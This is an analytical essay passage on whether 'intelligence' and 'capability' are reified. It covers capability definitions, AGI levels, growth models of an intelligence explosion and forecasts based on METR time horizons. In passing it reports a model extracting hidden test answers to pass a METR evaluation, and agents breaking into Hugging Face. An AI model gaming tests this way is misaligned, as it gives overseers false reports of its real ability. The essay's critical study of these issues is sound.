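Realism does affect what counts as evidence for the first premise. A realist will take progress in mathematics as a sign of better hacking and persuasion to come, while a pluralist will want a separate test of each dangerous ability. The two may therefore disagree about how much warning the world will get, even if they agree about what a dangerous system could do. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists favour rules based on general capability, while pluralists favour rules for each use, as in the European Union's AI Act. But the Act combines both approaches,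 since it also places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

### Intelligence as a pool of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts much of the reification critique but still expects AI at a superintelligent level. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he argues that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". He also thinks the word covers two separate properties, the ability to learn and the ability to do things. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, though they can do little, and adults intelligent because of what they can do, even if they learn slowly. A person with a certain kind of amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new.

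Drexler says that AI development usually separates learning from acting, which people do at the same time. Engineers train a model, test it and then put it to work. He complains that a vast literature on safety assumes machines that modify themselves while they work. It also refers to "The AI", as if a machine that could solve every problem had to be an individual being. He sees a collection of models that companies can copy, combine and replace, with some proving theorems and others designing proteins, and no sign that they will merge into a single being. He also regards improving AI as a set of research tasks, more and more of which machines already do. He therefore thinks people should ask how to use AI, rather than treat it as a single being and ask what it will do with them.

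Drexler accepts the first premise. He disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the second, because he denies that a highly capable system must have aims of its own. Evidence about how companies build and use their systems is relevant to that disagreement. Drexler is a little unfair to his opponents. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a population of advanced programs that could swap memories and skills might work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggested that it would then make more sense to track a goal than the particular programs carrying it out. A pool of services can therefore pursue an outcome without containing any separate persons, just as a company can keep the same strategy while its staff changes.

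In a footnote, Drexler concedes that powerful AI agents are possible and would pose a security challenge. He thinks their value is "surprisingly small", because other ways of organising the same abilities would work as well and be easier to control. That may be true of the engineering, but companies are building agents anyway. Customers like to hand over a whole job, and an agent that can take one on without further instructions saves them from managing a pool.

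## Does the word "capability" escape the objection?

The capabilities reply replaces the question of how intelligent a machine is with the question of what it can do. Critics answer that this repeats the mistake with a new word, because a capability is a construct too. People observe a model's attempts to hack computers, count the successes and infer an ability they can't observe, much as Spearman inferred *g* from school marks. They may then use that ability to explain the same successes, saying that the model broke in because it has strong hacking capabilities. This can be as empty as the explanation a student doctor gives in a play by Molière, that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to send people to sleep.

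### Succeeding if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that saying a model has a capability means, roughly, that it would reliably succeed at a task if it tried.

They reach this definition by ruling out simpler ones. A single success isn't enough to show an ability, because a program that picks every word at random will very occasionally produce a correct proof. A single failure doesn't rule an ability out either. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but might get one wrong in bad light, and language models likewise do much better with some prompts than with others. Even reliable success can be a coincidence. If all the forgeries in a collection happen to be in poor condition, Kevin could sort them correctly by looking for wear, without knowing anything about the Ming dynasty.

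The condition about trying excludes coincidences of this kind, and it also keeps refusals from counting as failures. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 phishing emails. The model refuses 60 times, and 38 of the other 40 emails are convincing. Its success rate is 38% overall but 95% when it tries. Someone worried about criminals needs the second figure, because a criminal may get around the refusals.

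### What a model is trying to do

"Trying" sounds like the kind of mental word that the capabilities reply was meant to avoid. Harding and Sharadin give it a thin meaning, close to Dennett's intentional stance. On their account, a model is trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. To test this, a researcher changes the input in some ways that matter to the task and some that don't.

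Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks it to add 23 and 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". Suppose the user has also told the model to answer 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but it will stay the same when 23 becomes 24, so the model wasn't trying to add. A model can also pass this test and still get its sums wrong, just as a person can try and fail.

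Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to a sentence matters, so there are almost no irrelevant changes to try. The test also can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same output, such as understanding a language and handling its word statistics perfectly. They think researchers may sometimes need to look inside the model to learn what it is trying to do.

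METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case than addition. When the model extracted the hidden answers, it was arguably trying to pass the test rather than write the software. If so, METR should discard those attempts on Harding and Sharadin's account. The one calculation in which METR did so gave a very uncertain time horizon. Harding and Sharadin warn that the more attempts researchers discard, the less they can conclude from the rest.

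Their definition also faces a counterexample. If safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can amend the definition to require that the model has some real chance of doing something that would lead to success. Existing safety training is far less thorough than in this example. In their view, it mostly changes how often a model tries, and clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

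On this analysis, a capability is a pattern in what a model would do rather than an extra ingredient inside it. Similarly, nobody sees a glass's fragility, but people who call it fragile correctly predict what will happen if they drop it. The critics are right that a capability is a construct, but that alone is no more damaging than it was for temperature. For the objection to succeed, they need to find an inference that goes beyond the pattern.

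### "Capabilities, not processes"

The best-known attempt to define AGI by capabilities alone is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which adopts the rule "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Under this rule, a system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI. The paper defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that scientists can measure what a machine does but don't agree on how to test for consciousness.

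The framework rates performance and generality separately. Above the lowest level, it compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate.

| Level | Standard of performance | Example limited to a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
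| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold |

A general system earns a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but didn't fix it. A system that beats every human at 85 tasks out of 100 is a superintelligence if the threshold is 80%, but not if it is 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the framework only partial credit for testability, because it lists requirements for a future test but doesn't provide one that anyone could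 run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, still calls the distance between AI systems and human cognitive abilities unclear.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue that such definitions look neutral but contain value judgments. Morris and colleagues offer a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The best standards for one of these purposes may be wrong for another, and anyone assessing risks must first decide which risks matter most. Morris and colleagues also call shared standards useful without saying for whom.

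Physical tasks are the clearest example. Morris and colleagues leave them out of the requirements for AGI, although, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out, it is no harder to test whether a robot can make coffee than whether a program can write an essay. Morris and colleagues observe that machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. That is a reason to expect machines to fail such a test, but it doesn't show that cooking takes no intelligence. Two forecasters could agree about what every machine will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI will have arrived, if only one of them counts physical tasks.

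Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, saying that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but according to press reports they cite, the company's agreement with Microsoft defined it as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. They also describe a "generality debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that programmers must fix later. A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, and so what would count as a failure.

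They concede that a better definition might solve these problems. But they think people attach so many hopes and fears to the term "AGI" that even a careful definition won't determine how others understand it. They ask researchers to pursue many specific goals instead.

People who expect superintelligence have given similar advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Alexandr Wang wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, says that the term "AGI" is not very useful. It recommends watching specific abilities in cyberattack, virology and AI research, since a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes. But it keeps the word "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at "virtually all tasks", which leaves the list of tasks as open as any definition of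 AGI does.

Naming particular capabilities is an improvement, but someone who speaks of "expert-level virology" can still reify the capability by giving a broad name to success on a few tasks, by assuming that the ability will carry over to new situations, or by assuming that it will change the world.

### From sampled tasks to a named ability

A virology exam might contain a few hundred questions, but virology also includes keeping cells alive and noticing that a culture is contaminated. Someone who treats virology as a single thing a model has will expect a model that does well on the questions to be good at the rest too. This is a reasonable expectation for human virologists, because they learned both in the same laboratories.

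Some researchers use the word "capability" more strictly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar conditions. Neither the name of a benchmark nor the result of a single item is a capability, since a model may fail an item because the question was ambiguous or the marking program misread the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as having a capability for a task if its chance of success, within a fixed computing budget, is above a chosen threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

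The right threshold depends on the task. Nobody would hire an accountant who got 5% of tax returns right. But suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network and can make 50 independent attempts. Its chance of getting in at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, a single success may be enough to cause concern. "The model can break into this network" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker gives a success rate and a number of attempts.

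### From the ability to new situations

An ability may also depend on the setting in which researchers measured it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a generic ability from one that is specific to a deployment, the setting in which people use the model. If Kevin has memorised every vase that an auction house sells, he can do the auctioneer's job, but he will be no help with a vase he hasn't seen. Both descriptions of him are correct, but it would be a mistake to use his record at the auction house to predict how he would do at a museum.

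A test score can misrepresent how well a system will do at work simply because the mix of cases differs. Suppose a system handles 95% of ordinary legal queries correctly and 40% of unusual ones. If unusual queries make up a tenth of the test, it scores 89.5%. If they make up half of the work at a particular firm, the same system will handle only 67.5% of that firm's queries correctly. The test may still have been fair for a firm with fewer unusual queries.

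A model's surroundings can also hide an ability. If a company puts a perfect filter between a model and its users, the users can't get harmful instructions, but the model can still write them, and anyone who steals it and runs it without the filter will get them. In a milder case, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work. They still define AGI by potential rather than deployment. That definition is sensible for someone guarding against theft or misuse, but it leads an employer to overestimate what staff will get from the product.

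### From ability to effect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most influential case that ability and effect are different. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject the picture of AI as "a separate species". They divide intelligence into capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. According to a summary of the essay, people owe their power mainly to tools, not to raw intelligence, and the word "superintelligence" conflates capability with power.

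In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan applies this to law. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. A test of a model can't establish whether a product built on it will be useful, partly because the product has to work every time, not just most of the time.

The distinction is sound but less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. If power comes from tools, a machine with access to them can have power too, and companies are giving AI agents access to email, code and bank accounts. It then matters who grants that access and whether they can withdraw it.

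Two studies from 2026 measured how much of a model's ability translates into practical effects. In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some had help from mid-2025 LLMs, and the others had only the internet. The series was completed by 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet group. A model may be able to explain how to keep cells alive even if a beginner using it still can't do so. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and this trial tested the second.

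If the two groups were about equal in size, about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. That is too few to show that the LLMs made no difference, let alone that they did harm, and companies have since released much stronger models. The trial does show that nobody could have predicted the effect on novices from the models' knowledge of biology.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but their releases of finished software by only 30%. The gap could arise because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 days, 36 for coding and 64 for everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 days, so the release takes 77 and the team can produce 30% more releases in a year. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the number by only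 56%, unless AI also shortened the other 64 days. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no corresponding rise in downloads, which also depend on whether anyone wants the software.

AI can have some effects with less cooperation from people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't have to persuade anybody to adopt their work. The gap between ability and effect is probably narrower for attacks than for useful products, so figures on software releases are a poor guide to the danger from hacking.

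Some who expect much faster progress accept that the gap exists today. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and members of the opposing camp agreed that models would probably reach top marks on existing benchmarks by 2028, but that high scores would not mean AI could automate the corresponding work. They also agreed that, unless strong AGI came first, rare errors would keep AI out of settings that demand high reliability until at least the end of 2029. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, also accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much change AI could bring.

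*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes how long the gap will last. It comes from AI Futures, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The paper predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that every calculation of what AI "can't possibly do" will be moot. In the software example, the 64 days would shrink too, because machines would also do the deciding and checking.

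This is a fair reply to anyone who treats today's gap as permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor would themselves be reifying a measurement if they assumed that a ratio observed in 2026 must hold for systems unlike those of 2026. But AI 2027 predicts effects, and defining the systems as more capable doesn't establish that those effects will follow. It needs to explain how the systems would avoid the delays that experiments, permissions and customers now impose on people.

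### Claims that someone can check

Defenders of the capabilities reply can answer that making the claim precise solves all these problems. For example, someone might claim that a certain model, with certain software and a budget of $50 per attempt, will fix at least 80% of newly reported bugs in a given program at the first try. A sceptic can test this by collecting 100 new bugs and counting how many the model fixes. If it fixes only 60, the claim is almost certainly false, because a system with a true success rate of 80% would do that badly less than once in 10,000 such tests. Philosophers who disagree about whether the model understands programming would still get the same count.

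No count could similarly refute the claim that the model is "more intelligent" than a programmer. If the model failed to fix bugs, a believer could say that its intelligence lay elsewhere, and if it succeeded, a critic could say that fixing bugs wasn't real intelligence. Claims about capabilities have the large advantage that a count can refute them, even though a capability is a construct.

Using the word "capability" helps less as the claim gets broader. The first premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, that "AI systems will outperform people at tasks that confer power", doesn't specify the tasks, success rates or conditions. To make it checkable, a forecaster has to list the tasks, such as finding flaws in software or persuading voters, and give a success rate and conditions for each.

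Some abilities are also hard to test. Harding and Sharadin give the examples of scientific discovery and making new pathogens. Most people can't make scientific discoveries, and nobody understands the process well enough to write the answers in advance. With pathogens, it could be dangerous to build a system that had the ability. Researchers can test a model on harmless parts of such work, but they then have to infer whether it could do the dangerous task as a whole.

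## Does the intelligence explosion argument need intelligence to be a quantity?

Scientific discovery is hard to test for, but forecasters care especially about one kind, AI research. If AI systems can build better AI systems, and those can build better ones still, progress might speed up until machines are far more capable than people. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion. The name suggests a quantity that rises rapidly, so a critic who denies that intelligence is a quantity may think the argument fails at once.

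### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

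Good's definition needs no single scale, because it compares the machine with people one activity at a time, as dominance does. But his conclusion that an intelligence explosion would follow also needs an assumption about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come. Suppose every machine can design one slightly better than itself, but the first improvement takes a year, the second two years, the third four, and so on. The machines keep getting better, but they complete only six improvements in the first century, which is not an explosion.

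Bostrom tried to supply this in *Superintelligence* with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each extra unit of intelligence takes. If the system does its own design work, its optimization power rises as it gets smarter, so its intelligence grows faster and faster unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom called the equation merely qualitative until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms, and this is a serious gap.

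### The same progress on different scales

Suppose that a system's optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*, and that recalcitrance stays at 1. If *I* starts at 1, then after *t* years

*I* = e^*t*

This is exponential growth, and the curve gets steeper for ever. But a researcher could just as well record the natural logarithm of *I*, which puts all the systems in the same order. On that scale

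ln *I* = *t*

which is a straight line. The machines and the dates haven't changed, but intelligence now grows at a constant rate. Recalcitrance changes too. The system's design effort is still growing as e^*t*, yet it adds only one unit a year on the logarithmic scale, so each unit must be getting exponentially harder to add. Someone who says that intelligence stays equally easy to increase and someone who says that it gets exponentially harder may be describing the same history.

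Even whether growth reaches infinity can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a system's score on a test rises by ten percentage points a year, from 50% to 100%. The same results, expressed as the odds of a correct answer, are 1, 1.5, 2.3, 4, 9 and then infinity.

Whether growth is exponential therefore depends on the choice of scale, unless the units mean something. Biologists can say that bacteria multiply exponentially because they can count them. The logarithm of that count grows linearly, but it isn't the number of bacteria. Nobody can count units of intelligence in this way.

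Measures of real progress differ just as much. Epoch AI's index, fitted to benchmark scores, has risen by a roughly steady 14 to 15 points a year, while METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months. Economists who use Epoch AI's index sometimes raise e to the power of the index, and on that scale capability grows more than a millionfold a year. An hour of human work is at least a real unit, so one task can take twice as long as another, but it doesn't follow that a system that can do the longer task is twice as intelligent.

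Rescaling intelligence doesn't affect claims about order, as long as better systems stay above worse ones. It also doesn't affect dates, such as a forecast that AI will design a working chip without human help by 2029, or the time between two named achievements. But if machines took ten years to get from one achievement to the next and one year to reach a third, calling this an acceleration assumes that the second advance was not much smaller than the first. Claims about the speed of growth in intelligence, and so about an explosion of it, therefore need a scale that somebody can justify.

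### The explosion without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers offered a way around the problem in *The Singularity* (2010), in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaced intelligence with any self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where an increase in the capacity brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be an example, if a better programmer can write a program that exceeds its own programming ability by at least the same proportion. Other capacities that people care about, such as skill at science, would then rise too if they were even loosely correlated with the self-amplifying one.

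A pluralist can accept this version, since it concerns one capacity and leaves its links with others open to investigation. However, the word "proportionate" brings back the problem of scale, because "ten per cent better at programming" means little until somebody specifies what to count.

Economists measure research and its results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, forecasts that AI able to substitute for human research labour will compress decades of technological progress into years or months. The usual measure of results is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Unlike Wang's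 "1000x smarter", this multiple has a definite meaning.

### When research feeds on itself

The standard growth equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. In the notation of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, measured for now by its efficiency, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The parameter λ sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles whenever *A* does.

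Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r* = λ/β. Ideas get harder to find as *A* grows, so each time *A* doubles, research labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to keep progress at the same percentage rate. The workforce doubles when *A* does. If *r* is above 1, the required factor is less than 2, so progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, doubling isn't enough and progress slows down.

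Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01 by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's historical estimates for three areas of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The other column below shows the results if λ is half as large.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Extra labour needed after each doubling | 65% | 172% |
| Extra labour available | 100% | 100% |
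| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 124% |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | over 9 years |
| Growth rate by then, compared with the start | over 10 times | about one-seventh |

The evidence doesn't settle which column is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1. They measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips.

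A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Jones's model, as Ord describes it, keeps λ at or below 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

In the accelerating case, the equation also implies that infinitely many further doublings would happen in the two months after the ninth. Nobody expects that, and a forecaster who predicted it would be reifying the model. Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down at this point because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

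Ord says one reason for the breakdown is that the equation lets every improvement feed back instantly. A real loop takes time, because somebody has to train each new system before it can start work. Ord calls this the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the improvements are. This result doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence, because it comes from counting generations and the time they take. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

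Ord also says that a model of this kind describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because the computers end up running more researchers, not cleverer ones. He thinks the model may give a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he considers it "remarkably unclear" what *A* should stand for in a model of a true intelligence explosion.

### Objections from diminishing returns

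In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that those who predict a long period of accelerating growth are making a strong claim and haven't provided equally strong evidence for it. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a process, physical laws limit growth, and intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it.

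One of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find is Moore's law, which took 18 times as many researchers to sustain in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This evidence is in real units, so rescaling intelligence wouldn't change it. But it is less damaging to the intelligence explosion argument than it looks, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, and each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. A workforce of AI researchers that doubled whenever transistor counts did would easily meet that need, as long as it didn't have to wait for new factories.

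Bottlenecks are a bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which progress depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. The other process would limit the overall gain, just as the other steps in releasing software limit how much faster coding helps. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the second process too.

Thorstad's point about resources depends on the scale used to measure capability. He notes that performance at tasks such as chess and weather prediction has risen roughly in a straight line while computing power has grown exponentially, and he takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. Epoch AI's index follows a similar pattern, rising by about 4.5 points each time developers double the computing power for training. But Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index, and on that scale each doubling multiplies capability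 by about 90. The same data can therefore show steeply diminishing or enormously increasing returns, so they support neither Thorstad nor his opponents.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later the creator of the ARC benchmarks, made a related argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is specialised and depends on a body and a culture, and that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself. In his view, intelligence improves through civilisation, over many generations. He added that science is already self-improving, because its discoveries give scientists better tools, yet it advances at a roughly constant pace while using exponentially more resources.

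Yudkowsky replied the same year that human intelligence, though shaped by one environment, has proved general enough to take people to the moon. One can also accept Chollet's point about civilisation and reply that it counts against a single machine redesigning itself in isolation, whereas the economic models assume a large workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 for a day's research. If AI reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than it does today, that would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Twenty million copies of one model might well have the same ideas and blind spots, so the figure is a better guide to how much labour would be available than to how much it would discover. Measuring Chollet's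 "constant pace" also raises the familiar difficulty that someone must decide how large each discovery was.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress already speeds up AI research enough to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They trace a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. On their figures, growth sustains itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

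The observed gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey published with the Claude Mythos Preview model, engineers at Anthropic said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

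The conclusion of this calculation doesn't depend on the capability index's scale. If Epoch AI doubled every number, the gap between the two models would be 32 points. The observed gain would fall to about 4% per point and the threshold to about 8%, so the loop would fall short by the same proportion as before. Capability is only an intermediate step, so the calculation can leave it out. When algorithms become three times as efficient, research effort has to triple for growth to sustain itself. On the figures above, it rises by a factor of about 1.9.

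The estimate has weaknesses that changing the scale would not fix. It averages over the whole period since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the latest models add more per point than the earlier ones did. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also had to assume that research effort grew at the same rate as efficiency, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending.

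AI does more of the work of developing AI than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By the same figures, AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

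These figures measure AI's share of the work, whereas models of an intelligence explosion use its effect on the rate of progress. A company could raise AI's share of its code by having AI write a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the research AI led. If AI did a representative 26% of the work without any help from people, the same staff could get through 35% more, which is far less than four times as much. The rest of a fourfold increase would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

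A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides a measure in real units. According to The Decoder, entrants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took a person roughly 16 hours. METR found that AI agents had made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, because people keep reporting that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent's early gains are a poor guide to how much it can achieve alone.

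### What the September 2026 paper predicts

Chan and colleagues' paper carries unusual weight because its 22 signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The signatories warn that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that this might set off an intelligence explosion. They agree that current productivity gains are below the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

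The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses advances which "would otherwise take years into months or less". Cunningham and colleagues use a much stronger definition, on which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. The paper's definition avoids most of the problem of scale because it compares dates. Suppose three systems would appear in 2027, 2028 and 2029 without automated research, but the same three would all appear by March 2027 with it. That would be an explosion under the paper's definition, whatever numbers anyone gave to the systems' intelligence.

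Nobody can observe when the systems would have appeared otherwise, so researchers have to estimate it by projecting today's pace forward, and for that they need something to measure. The paper uses *A*, which it calls software quality. This is supposed to include new abilities as well as efficiency, but Chan and colleagues say it is "frustratingly" unclear how to trade one off against the other. To treat new abilities as extra researchers, they assume that the number of researchers a system is worth rises in proportion to its gains in capability, which they call a potentially questionable assumption. It may not hold in mathematics, for example, where one great mathematician might prove a theorem that a thousand mediocre ones never could.

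*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, for instance because research was already very productive, so a fast pace wouldn't by itself show that an explosion had begun. It adds that the self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that this need not happen at any particular level of capability. On that account, an explosion need not start with Good's ultraintelligent machine.

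The economic versions of the argument therefore don't need intelligence to be a quantity, but they reach a narrower conclusion than Good's. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones appear in their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. AI could become superhuman at making training cheaper while improving slowly at medicine or management, where feedback is slow and data are scarce. Good's broader conclusion still needs evidence that gains in the narrow abilities would spread to the broad ones.

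Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They say it might broaden if a system working on benchmarks discovered how models could learn from very few examples while in use. Chan and colleagues also say that AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper for policymakers, omits that qualification and warns that "we might rapidly obtain superintelligent AI systems".

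## Does "soon" mistake a forecasting model for the future?

People who expect superintelligence "soon" usually get their date by extending a trend. To do this, a forecaster has to choose a curve, a measure of ability, and a level that counts as superintelligence. Any of these choices can give the forecast a feature that comes from the model rather than the world.

### From a trend to a date

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR set the pattern for AI forecasts based on time horizons, the length of task that a system completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which means the horizon itself grows exponentially. The slope implied that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025.

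They chose 167 hours, a person's working month, as their target. They cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that a machine able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task would also beat people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They added that new employees start to be useful after about a month, once they have learned how their workplace operates.

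METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month is

log₂(167/12) = 3.8

At 207 days each, these doublings would take 786 days, until about April 2028. But METR (2026) had re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks and found a doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the doublings would take 338 days, until early January 2027.

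Later results provide a rough check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. By September, when Astra came out, the faster trend would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to 62, and the slower one to 24. A 40-hour week lies between them and corresponds to a doubling about every four months. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month after another 2.1 doublings, in April 2027. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is loose, but for tasks like METR's the 2028 date now looks too late.

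### What the error bars leave out

Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time. In the example above, that range puts the working month between October 2027 and August 2028. The later figure of 89 days is far outside the interval. The interval covers uncertainty about the growth rate, assuming a single exponential fits all the data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that growth changed pace in 2024.

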